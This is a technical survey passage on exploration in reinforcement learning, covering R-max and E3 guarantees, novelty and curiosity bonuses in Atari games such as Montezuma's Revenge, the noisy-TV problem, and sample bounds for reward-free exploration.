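*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) compares several forms of theoretical guarantee. A regret bound limits the total reward an agent loses while it learns. A "PAC-MDP" guarantee (for "probably approximately correct") limits the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. Other guarantees concern an agent that stops after a while and outputs a near-optimal policy. All of these guarantees judge the agent by its return for one given reward.

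Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove a PAC-MDP bound for R-max. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it limits the number of poor steps, those where the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal, to S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶). S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the factor that discounts rewards for each step of delay. The bound does not limit when the poor steps occur or how poor they are. For tasks with episodes of H steps, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, credit Dann and Brunskill (2015) with a requirement of about SAH²/ε² episodes. On the 40-step chain with ε = 0.1, that is about 13 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with a trillion for random search.

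These results assume that the agent can recognise each state and that there are few enough states to count. Strehl and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to S × A. A screen of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states, so an agent could almost never visit any of them m times. Researchers later tackled this problem by estimating counts with neural networks.

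The results also assume a fixed environment. Brafman and Tennenholtz regard them as mainly relevant where the agent can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, a single early mistake might trap it in a bad state before it could have learned to avoid the mistake.

### Two corridors

An agent can meet all these guarantees and still have large gaps in its data. Kearns and Singh note that an E3 agent may never build a complete model of its environment if it can earn a high return without one. This saves effort when the reward is known, but unknown test tasks may depend on the parts of the environment that the agent did not model.

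Suppose an agent starts each 20-step episode at a fork between two corridors. Both work like the chain, except that a wrong action ends the episode. The left corridor takes five correct actions and leads to a room that gives one point for each of the 15 remaining steps. The right corridor takes 15 correct actions and leads to a room that gives no points. The agent knows only that no step can earn more than one point.

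An R-max agent with m = 1 explores both corridors at first. After k unrewarded steps, it assumes that an untried action will earn 20 − k points, one for each remaining step. Once the agent earns 15 points on the left, it goes right only while it expects an untried action there to earn more than 15. This is no longer the case once it has learned the first five steps, and from then on it always goes left (if it breaks ties in favour of what it knows). This is correct because even a full point for every remaining step on the right would only equal what it already earns. The agent may get further by luck on its last few visits to the right, but a mistake ends the episode, and the chance of guessing all ten remaining steps correctly is 1 in 1,024.

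Now the observer changes the reward so that the left room gives nothing and the right room gives one point for each of the five remaining steps. If the agent must act on the data it already has, it has to guess which actions to take in the part of the right corridor that it never learned. Averaged over all the ways its exploration could have ended, its chance of reaching the right room is about 1 per cent. In nearly every case its data contain nothing about the last steps of the corridor, so the coverage ratio for the policy it now needs is infinite.

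Every failed episode rules out one wrong action, so the agent could have collected the missing data on the rest of the corridor with at most ten more failures. In each, it would have given up the 15 points it could have earned on the left, for a total loss of at most 150 points. An agent that might face either reward probably should have accepted that loss, but it had no reason to if it would only ever face the first.

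If the agent is told about the change and can explore again afterwards, it can plan with the new reward and soon recover. The version of R-max that Strehl and colleagues analyse uses only the first m observations of each state-action pair. Without being told, an agent running it would never detect that the left room had stopped giving reward, and would keep going there.

The other methods do not reliably explore the right corridor either. An agent using Thompson sampling also stops going right once the right corridor is not the better choice in any model it could draw. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 keeps going right in about 5 per cent of episodes, but it then chooses at random, so half of its remaining attempts end at each step. In 10,000 episodes, it would enter the right corridor about 500 times and reach the tenth step about once.

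Better prior knowledge can narrow coverage further. Strehl and colleagues let the agent start with any upper limits on value that it knows are valid, instead of assuming the maximum everywhere. Their refined bound for R-max then counts only the state-action pairs whose initial limit is at least the best achievable value in that state, minus ε. If a floor plan showed the agent that the right room was 15 steps away and that only the rooms gave reward, it would start with an upper limit of five points on the right corridor's value. It would then learn the left corridor and never enter the right one.

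One version of E3 achieves wider coverage. In step 4, the agent needs to know the best possible return to judge whether its plan comes close. For an agent without this information, Kearns and Singh put exploration first. The agent keeps setting out for unknown states as long as it has a reasonable chance of reaching one, so it visits everything within reach, including the whole right corridor, before it tries to earn any reward. Kearns and Singh suggest that practical versions should lean towards exploitation instead, which makes sense for a known reward but would bring back the gap in coverage. Jin and colleagues point out that R-max can also provide this wider coverage if it runs without any reward, although it then needs many more samples than methods designed for the purpose.

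## Novelty and curiosity bonuses in deep reinforcement learning, from 2015

R-max relies on counting visits to each state, but an agent that learns a video game from the screen rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. From 2015, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions or estimate their value, developed measures of novelty that work without exact counts. Most of them added the measure to the reward:

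training reward = environment reward + β × bonus

The agent computes the *exploration bonus* itself, and the constant β sets its weight. The bonus is high in situations that look new and falls as they become familiar. An ordinary learning algorithm then maximises the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus, so the agent can learn to take many steps to reach something new.

Much of this work used one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards. Until 2016, most published agents scored close to zero.

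### Pseudo-counts

A familiar screen teaches a model little, so the amount a model learns from one more sighting can stand in for a count. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a density model, which gives every possible screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of screen x before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has learned from that one sighting. If the model were a simple table with N sightings of x among n screens, these would be

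ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Substituting N = ρn into the second equation gives n = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

This N is the *pseudo-count*. If one sighting raises a screen's probability from 2 to 3 per cent, n is 97 and N is 1.94, so the agent behaves as if it had seen the screen about twice before. If the probability rises only from 2 to 2.01 per cent, N is about 196. A screen the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count well above zero if it resembles familiar ones.

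Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 after 100 sightings. The square root comes from the theory of small MDPs, where Kolter and Ng had shown in 2009 that an agent whose bonus shrinks as fast as 1/N may explore too little for a PAC-MDP guarantee.

The team tested the pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, but stayed well below it. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 rooms consistently within 50 million frames. One run was scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

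### Prediction error and the curiosity module

An agent can also treat its own prediction errors as a sign of novelty. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, Levine and Abbeel, 2015) gave agents a bonus wherever a learned model of the game mispredicted what came next. The model predicted learned features of the screen rather than raw pixels, because errors in predicting pixels can come mostly from details that do not matter.

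The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2017, chooses the features by their connection to the agent's actions:

1. An embedding network turns each state s into a list of numbers, φ(s).
2. An inverse model receives φ(s) for two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. The embedding learns from the errors in these guesses.
3. A forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ for the next state. The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual value.

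The embedding tends to leave out clouds drifting across the background, because they do not help predict the action. It may also leave out something important that the agent cannot immediately affect.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this kind of curiosity in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without any environment reward. They also hid the end of each episode from the agent, because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. With ICM's features, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In a few games, curiosity did worse than random play. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

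Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers put points and new things in the same places. If so, high scores in these games are weak evidence that curiosity would prepare an agent for tasks that weren't designed this way.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the prediction of the next screen with an artificial problem, which is to predict the output of a neural network with fixed random weights. This target network turns every screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, is trained to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent visits, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The error is small on familiar screens because the predictor has been trained on them.

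In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target network everywhere, and the bonus would then disappear for unseen screens too. To check this, the team trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit was high when the training set contained few examples of it, and fell as more were added. At least on these images, then, ordinary training did not teach the predictor to copy the target on digits that were rare in the training data.

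Random network distillation (RND) also counts future bonuses past "game over", but not future game score. If the bonus stopped counting when the player died, the agent would avoid a risky jump into an unknown room. If the game score carried on counting, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent therefore learns two value estimates, one for each kind of reward, and adds them.

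RND agents trained without the game score consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. When trained on both the game score and the novelty bonus, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Burda and colleagues believed RND was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their experiments used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

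### Go-Explore

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) blamed the limits of bonus-driven agents on two failures, *detachment* and *derailment*. Detachment can happen when an agent explores the first half of a left corridor, then happens to turn right and spends a long time there. It has already used up the bonuses along the first half of the left corridor, so it has no bonus to draw it back towards the unexplored half. Derailment happens when an agent heads back to a promising place but its own random actions throw it off course. If 5 per cent of its actions are random and the route takes 100 exact steps, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting there without a random action.

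Go-Explore avoids both by remembering places and returning to them before it explores:

1. The agent keeps an archive of "cells", each of which groups screens that look alike once shrunk to a tiny grey picture. For each cell it stores a route and a saved copy of the game.
2. It picks a cell, favouring those it has rarely chosen.
3. It returns there by reloading the saved game.
4. It takes random actions from that point, adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it finds a better one.

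The stored routes work only if the game responds identically every time, so in a second phase a neural network learns to follow the best ones despite random disturbances. The method averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and over 650,000 when the cells used hand-picked information such as the player's position and keys. These scores are not comparable with RND's, because RND agents could not reload a saved game. A later version of Go-Explore learned to return to a cell by playing, which matters for agents that cannot reload a saved state.

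### The same agent with different bonuses

The published scores came from different agents with different amounts of training, so they do not isolate what the bonuses contributed. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested pseudo-counts, ICM and RND separately on the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep value learning. They trained every version for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play. They tuned each bonus only on Montezuma's Revenge and kept the same settings for other games.

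On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy exploration did poorly, while the agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. Pseudo-counts, the oldest of the three bonuses, reached about 5,000 and matched the newer ones. But on the study's other five hard games, the bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy, which clearly beat them on Gravitar. All the agents scored far below human level.

Taïga and colleagues also conclude that bonuses typically hurt performance on easy games. Most of that harm came from pseudo-counts, which did worse than epsilon-greedy on every game in the original Atari training set except Seaquest. RND and ICM only matched epsilon-greedy on that set. A later version of the paper, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga, 2020), suggests that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may be due more to changes in the agents' architecture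 than to better exploration.

The benchmark used only RND's bonus, without the separate treatment of the two rewards, and about a tenth of the original training. These differences probably explain why RND fell short of its published result. Taïga and colleagues acknowledge both, though they expect that the extra techniques would help other bonuses too. Bonuses might also pull ahead on the other hard games with more training, which a test of 200 million frames cannot rule out. The benchmark provides stronger evidence that settings that worked on the one game used for tuning did not carry over to games the researchers had set aside.

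### The noisy television

Another weakness of prediction error is that it can be high either because the agent lacks experience or because the outcome is random. Suppose a fair coin shows 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however many the agent has seen. A new corridor might give an error of 1 on the first visit and almost nothing after a few more. Over 1,000 tosses, the coin earns the agent a total bonus of 250, so a curious agent would keep tossing it. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a television that shows random static.

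In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues used a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. An agent without a bonus never found the reward, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television on a wall and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still succeeded after long training. ICM's features did not prevent this slowdown, because the agent's own action caused the noise.

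RND should cope better, since its target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so a television with 30 channels soon becomes familiar. But a television with an enormous supply of pictures keeps showing unfamiliar screens. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with one from a large collection of photographs. RND and ICM agents both got stuck on it. Counting has the same weakness if every new picture counts as a new state.

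Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap that was already part of the game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves and re-enters. A curious agent with ICM's features learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze, so the higher score would have wrongly suggested better exploration.

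### Separating noise from ignorance

One remedy is to train several models and use the variance of their predictions as the agent's bonus. In a new corridor, the models have little data to learn from, so their predictions differ. After enough tosses of the coin, they all predict 0.5, so the variance falls to zero even though each of them is still wrong by the same amount. The drawback is that the agent has to train and run several models.

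Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network that predicts both the next state and how far off that prediction is likely to be because of randomness. The agent then subtracts the expected noise:

bonus = (prediction error)² − η × predicted variance

With η = 1, the bonus for the coin is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In small grid worlds, a noisy television greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary curious agent visited but barely affected this agent. In Bank Heist, the same correction led the agent to cover more of the maze but score lower. The paper warns that the network cannot be relied on to separate the two kinds of error exactly, and that its variance estimates may be poor in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent needs them.

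The third remedy goes back to Schmidhuber in 1991. It rewards *learning progress*, the amount by which a prediction has improved, so a hopeless prediction and a perfect one both earn nothing. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a version called Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM. The agent updates its model of the environment at regular intervals, and a second network learns what error the model made before its latest update. The bonus is

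expected log error before the update − log error now

The old and new models have the same error on the coin, so the bonus is about zero. Hou and colleagues prove that comparing the new model with one saved copy of the old one can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something, so they use an expected error. They also prove that their bonus is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information, under simplifying assumptions that include evenly distributed Gaussian noise.

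In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM reached 1,434 when the maze had a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when one of the agent's actions triggered random photographs, more than any rival in each case. Without noise, EDT, which rewards distance from states earlier in the episode, reached the most places, 1,276.

The table shows their results for a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action replaced the observation with random numbers.

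| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 91% | 61% |
| ICM's features | 91% | 13% |
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33% | 13% |

Noise reduced LPM's performance the least, but disagreement did better without noise. With five runs each and a standard deviation of almost 15 points for LPM in the noisy version, the gap between 67 and 61 per cent could easily be due to chance. Hou and colleagues also tested the methods on Atari games with and without added noise, and LPM did best in four of the six combinations. In Montezuma's Revenge it began to score within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for RND. LPM's inventors ran these comparisons themselves, and no one seems to have repeated them with the controls that Taïga and colleagues used.

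### A machine with an alarm

An agent that ignores noise may still miss the most useful thing it could learn. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) set aside the practical difficulties of learning and ask what a policy would do if it maximised each bonus perfectly.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent's first action permanently commits it to one of two modes. If it *inspects*, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes dark. If it *plays*, the display stays on and responds to each button press with a digit that depends on the button and a random colour. The agent already knows the rule behind these digits, so it has nothing to learn from them. In both modes, the agent notices if the alarm rings.

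Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if someone with its record could simulate the other's record, to any desired accuracy, in every world the agent considers possible. An agent that inspected can simulate the record of one that played, because it has heard the same alarm and knows the display's rule, which lets it generate the digits and colours with a few coin tosses.

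The reverse is impossible, because after any period of silence an agent that played has the same record whether the alarm will ring later or never. If it answers "it will ring" with probability p, it is wrong with probability p if the alarm never rings and 1 − p if it does, so in at least one of these cases it is wrong at least half the time. Inspection is the only informative choice, and three familiar bonuses lead the agent to skip it.

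The count bonus for each observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen that reading. The machine has four possible readings. After inspection nearly every reading is zero, so the bonuses from 100 observations total at most about 20. An agent that plays can keep the readings varied and collect about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection if the scoring period lasts at least 64 steps.

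The surprise bonus rewards improbable observations. The first reading gives an average bonus of two bits in both modes. After that, a playing agent receives one more bit at every display step because the colour is random, while an inspecting agent receives nothing because the display is dark.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence a later observation. Empowerment is one bit when the display is on and responds to the buttons, and zero when it is off. An agent that maximises its average empowerment over time therefore never inspects.

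In separate small MDPs, Viteri and colleagues tested objectives that score the states an agent visits. In each MDP, one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works.

| Objective | What policies that maximise it do |
|---|---|
| State entropy, which is highest when visits are spread evenly | Move to a random, uninformative state and stay there |
| Skill diversity (DIAYN), which rewards behaviours an onlooker could tell apart | Read the unknown fact at most half the time |
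| Maximum occupancy, which rewards varied actions and outcomes | Read it a third of the time |

In the state-entropy result, an agent can stay put within an episode and still spread out overall, because the average is taken over many episodes that end in different states. Researchers later used state entropy to explore before the reward is known.

### Objectives that choose to inspect

*Information gain* rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty about which world it is in. An agent that maximises either information gain or *Brier gain*, the sum of the squared changes in its probabilities, inspects the alarm if the scoring period is finite or later rewards count for less. If the period is endless and rewards are not discounted, the agent is indifferent, because its total reward is the same whatever it does (two bits for information gain and 2/3 for Brier gain).

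The reason is the agent's initial beliefs. It gives the alarm an even chance of never ringing, and each successive delay half the probability of the one before. After ten silent alarm steps, the chance that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 1,025. An agent that trusts these beliefs loses little by playing and waiting. Skipping inspection is a serious mistake only if we judge the agent by the worst case, in which the alarm is set for a time later than the agent has waited. That standard suits an agent preparing for an unknown test, but someone who cared only about average performance could reasonably be unconcerned by the example.

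Two other measures of changing belief also favour inspection but fail in other cases. Suppose a world contains four unknown bits. One action reveals all four at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is four bits for the first action and three for the second. A bonus that adds up the absolute changes in probability gives 1.875 for the first action but 1 for each bit revealed by the second, or 3 in total, so it rewards the agent more for learning less. A related measure, based on square roots of the probabilities, has the same flaw.

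Viteri and colleagues prove that any strict improvement in exploration raises total information gain and total Brier gain if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each a nonzero probability, and rewards are not discounted. With infinitely many worlds, the guarantee needs further technical conditions, which the alarm example violates. LPM tracks information gain under its own assumptions, so it may share some of this advantage. But Viteri and colleagues also give an example in which a policy maximises compression progress, a relative of learning progress, while exploring worse than another policy.

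They also add up the errors in simulating other policies' records to construct a score that rewards every strict improvement, for any collection of worlds. No algorithm can compute this score in general. In a small planning test with 22 collections of worlds, a simplified version beat Brier gain in 18, tied in two and lost in two. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins over Brier gain, and they do not claim a general advantage.

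No objective lets an agent learn everything if the environment forces it to choose what to learn. In another of their examples, the first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other permanently unavailable, so the agent can only choose which one to learn.

### Novelty and the test tasks

None of these bonuses uses the target distribution q, which describes the observer's test. Each compares a situation with the agent's past experience, using the features its networks distinguish. If the test depends on a difference those features miss, the agent will treat the relevant situations as familiar and not explore them further.

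Burda and colleagues found that the choice of features affected whether practice on one level of Super Mario Bros. helped curious agents on another. The agents practised without any score. Practice helped on a second level with the same daytime colours, whether the agent used ICM's features or those of a random network, but on a level set at night it helped only the agent with ICM's features. The researchers could not have known in advance which features the next level would require.

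Choosing the weight β involves a similar guess. Suppose an agent has found 15 points at the end of a left corridor but has not learned the last ten steps of the right one. With the bonus that Bellemare and colleagues used, each new state adds at most 0.5, so ten new states add about five points and the agent keeps going left. If β were ten times as large, the same states would add about 50 points, and the agent would have reason to go right. Whether going right would be worth the lost points depends on whether the observer will ever put a reward there.

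An agent that knows its goal can do better than seek novelty in general. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that gives the agent a single goal state but no reward or bonus. The agent heads for states whose learned features resemble those of the goal. When a route fails, training makes the features of the states along it less similar to the goal's, so the agent tries elsewhere. After the agent finds the goal, training makes the features of the states on the successful route more similar to the goal's. This narrows the search towards the goal, but an agent that doesn't know its test tasks has no goal state to compare with.

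## Exploration before the reward is known, from 2018

Sometimes an agent has no goal while it explores. A developer may want a robot to practise in a building before anyone has decided which jobs it will do there, or may expect to redesign the reward several times by trial and error. From 2018, theorists asked what data an agent should collect when the reward is not yet known but the environment will stay the same. In the two-corridor example, the agent would have to learn the way to both rooms before anyone told it which one held the reward.

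### Spreading visits evenly

One approach is to visit every state equally often, as far as the environment allows. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, measure how evenly a policy spreads its visits by their entropy. If d(s) is the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, then

entropy = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

A policy that divides its time equally among four rooms has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that spends 97 per cent of its time in one room and 1 per cent in each of the others has an entropy of 0.24 bits. *Maximum-entropy exploration* means looking for the policy with the highest entropy.

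If the agent knows a target distribution q over states, it can try to match q instead, which researchers call *state marginal matching*. It then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence depends on the order in which one compares the two distributions:

KL(d‖q) = Σ d(s) log [d(s)/q(s)]

KL(q‖d) = Σ q(s) log [q(s)/d(s)]

When q is uniform, minimising KL(d‖q) is the same as maximising entropy, while KL(q‖d) penalises gaps in coverage more heavily. If a policy spreads its visits evenly over 99 of 100 states and never enters the last one, its entropy is 99.8 per cent of the maximum, but KL(q‖d) is infinite, as is the coverage ratio. Hazan and colleagues used KL(q‖d) in their experiments.

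An agent cannot simply average policies action by action to spread its visits. Suppose it starts in the middle of a long line, and one policy always walks left while another always walks right. If the agent tosses a coin once per episode to choose between them, it ends every ten-step episode ten places from the start. If it tosses a coin at every step, it gets that far in only one episode in 512. Hazan and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a weighted list of whole policies and draw one at the start of each episode. It builds the list as follows:

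1. It estimates how often the present mixture visits each state.
2. It gives each state a reward of roughly −log d(s), so a state with half the visits pays 0.7 and a state with 1 per cent of them pays 4.6. A small constant inside the logarithm keeps the reward finite for states with no visits.
3. It uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.
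4. It adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight, scales down the other weights and returns to step 1.

These rewards resemble novelty bonuses, but an agent that follows a bonus may stop visiting places once they are familiar. The mixture keeps the earlier policies, so it continues to visit those places.

Hazan and colleagues prove that, with S states, the mixture gets within ε of the maximum entropy after a number of rounds that grows as S/ε², ignoring logarithms. They tested the method on two small control problems and on Ant, a simulated four-legged body. Entropy rose steadily, and Ant reached more distinct positions as the mixture grew. They compared the method only with an agent that acted at random, and they call the experiments a proof of concept.

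High entropy does not guarantee that the data will be useful for a later task. If an agent can visit 1,000 states equally often, each state it ignores lowers the entropy by only about 0.001 (in natural logarithms). An agent that settles for an entropy within 0.01 of the maximum could therefore ignore nine states completely, and the test might take place in one of them. Jin and colleagues analyze an objective that averages log d(s) over all S states. They calculate that an error of about 1/S in this objective is small enough to prepare the agent for any later reward. At that error, the number of samples in their calculation grows as S⁵, although they don't claim that the method needs so many.

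### Two phases

Jin and colleagues instead defined the problem by what the agent must be able to do after exploring. In the *exploration phase*, the agent acts for a number of episodes of H steps each and records states and actions but no rewards. In the *planning phase*, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step and must compute a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. With high probability, the same data must be good enough to do this for every possible reward function, including one an adversary designs after seeing the data.

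An agent can learn little about a state it can hardly ever reach. Jin and colleagues call a state *δ-significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it then with probability at least δ. They set δ to ε/(2SH²). For an environment with S = 1,000 states, episodes of H = 10 steps and an acceptable loss of ε = 0.2 points, δ is one in a million.

Ignoring the states below this threshold loses little reward. Each of the H steps has at most S insignificant states, a policy reaches each one with probability below δ, and a mistake there loses at most H points. The total loss is therefore at most H × S × δ × H, which equals ε/2.

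The agent collects and uses its data in four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, it invents a reward of one point for being in that state at that step and nothing otherwise. It practises earning this reward with an existing algorithm and keeps every policy it tries.
2. It changes these policies so that they choose among all actions at random once they reach their target state.
3. It pools all the policies, draws one at random for each new episode and records what happens.
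4. When the real reward arrives, it estimates the transition probabilities from these records and plans in the resulting model.

With 1,000 states and 10 time steps, the first step alone involves 10,000 separate learning problems.

Let A be the number of actions. For every significant state s at step h, every action a and every policy π, the data satisfy

(probability that π takes a in s at step h) / (frequency of the same event in the data) ≤ 2SAH

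The factor of 2 arises because the agent practises until the policies it keeps for a state reach that state, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy does. The factor of A comes from choosing actions at random. The factor of SH arises because only one of the SH groups of policies is trained to reach any given state at a given step.

In the example with four actions, 2SAH is 80,000. If some policy could take a certain action in a certain state in every episode, the data would contain that event at least about once every 80,000 episodes. This frequency is low, but the bound holds for every policy at once. It limits the stricter form of concentrability, which takes the maximum over all policies, for all but the insignificant states.

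### The price of not knowing the reward

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) compares how many episodes an agent needs depending on what it knows about the reward. In *reward-agnostic* exploration, the reward will come from a small set fixed in advance, while in *reward-free* exploration it can be anything. The transition probabilities can change between time steps, which adds a factor of H to the requirement quoted earlier for a known reward. The table gives the values of the formulas for S = 1,000, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.2, without constants and logarithms.

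| Setting | Order of the number of episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Known reward, or one from a small fixed set | H³SA/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Any reward | H³S²A/ε² | 10¹¹ |
| Any reward, using R-max | H¹¹S²A/ε³ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by S. A simulator running a million steps per second would need about 17 minutes for 10⁸ episodes and about 12 days for 10¹¹. Ménard and colleagues published an algorithm in 2021 that achieves the order in the second row. Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by constant and logarithmic factors.

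The last row is for a version of R-max that receives a reward of 1 in states it has not yet explored well and 0 elsewhere. Jin and colleagues show that this number of episodes is enough, but not that R-max needs so many.

The extra factor of S arises because someone who chooses the reward later can exploit errors in the agent's estimates. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 rooms with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. It has typically seen each room ten times, give or take about three. If a reward fixed beforehand pays in 500 of the rooms, the agent's estimate of the chance of being paid is typically off by half a percentage point, because most of the errors cancel. An adversary who has seen the data could instead choose a reward that pays only in the rooms that came up too often. The agent would then overestimate its chance by about 12.5 percentage points. To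 reduce that error to half a point, it would need more than 600 times as much data.

Jin and colleagues built their worst case by placing many copies of this situation at the ends of a branching tree, so the agent must learn a full set of probabilities for a number of states proportional to S. Ridel and Cohen let the agent wait at the start and let the probabilities change at each time step. The reward can then depend on the agent leaving at a particular step and going to a particular place, so the agent must learn a separate set of probabilities for each step.

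The timing of the test therefore matters as much as its secrecy. In Ridel and Cohen's procedure, the agent explores without looking at the rewards in the fixed set, and the size of the set affects only the number of episodes. The first row of the table covers an observer who writes 1,000 secret tasks before exploration begins, and the second covers one who studies the agent's data and then designs a test around its errors.

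The saving in the first row may be hard to obtain in practice, because H³SA/ε² is only the leading term as ε gets very small. For a small set of rewards, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm also needs about H⁴S²A/ε episodes, which is 2 × 10¹¹ in the example. At this accuracy, its bound is no better than the order of episodes needed to prepare for any reward. The leading term is the larger of the two only when ε is below 1/(SH), or 0.0001. Ridel and Cohen also list a 2020 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that needs H⁵SA/ε² episodes, about 10¹⁰ here, with no extra term.

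The original algorithm of Jin and colleagues has the same problem. The leading term of its bound is about 10¹³ episodes, but a second term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, comes to 2 × 10²⁰, which is more than the bound for R-max. Like the earlier bounds, all these numbers are for the worst case.

### A single policy that covers every other

Instead of learning to reach each state separately, an agent could in principle follow one policy that covers everything. Let μ(s,a,h) be a policy's occupancy, the probability that it takes action a in state s at step h. Ridel and Cohen consider the policy that minimises

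−Σ log μ(s,a,h)

over all states, actions and steps. This sum penalises neglect heavily, because −log μ grows without limit as μ approaches zero. Call the occupancy of the minimising policy μ*.

Now suppose the agent follows some other policy π in a small share t of its episodes. Its occupancy becomes (1 − t)μ* + tμ_π. Since μ* already gives the lowest possible sum, this change cannot lower it, so the rate of change at t = 0 cannot be negative:

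−Σ (μ_π − μ*)/μ* ≥ 0

The sum has SAH terms, and μ*/μ* equals 1 in each of them. Rearranging gives

Σ μ_π/μ* ≤ SAH

for every policy π. No term is negative, so no single ratio can exceed SAH either. In the simplest case, with one state, one step and four actions, μ* gives each action a probability of a quarter. A policy that always takes the first action has a ratio of 1/(1/4) = 4, exactly the limit.

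Ridel and Cohen use this inequality in a heuristic argument about how much data is enough. After N episodes, the agent has about Nμ* records of each combination of state, action and step, so its estimate for that combination is off by about 1/√(Nμ*). Weighting these errors by how often π meets them, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives

error in the return of π ≈ Σ μ_π/√(Nμ*) ≤ √(Σ μ_π) × √(Σ (μ_π/μ*)/N) ≤ √(SAH²/N)

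The last step uses the fact that a policy's occupancies add up to H, one for each time step. The error falls to ε when N is about SAH²/ε², which is 10⁷ episodes in the example. This figure is too low, because it is a tenth of the proven minimum order for a known reward. The reason is probably that the sketch treats everything that follows a transition as worth about one point, when it could be worth up to H.

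An agent could not follow this recipe directly anyway. To calculate μ*, it would need the transition probabilities that it is exploring to find out, and a single unreachable state would make the sum infinite. In the algorithm that Ridel and Cohen analyse fully, the agent replaces the calculation with rewards based on counts:

reward for a in s at step h = 1/(c + number of times it has done this so far)

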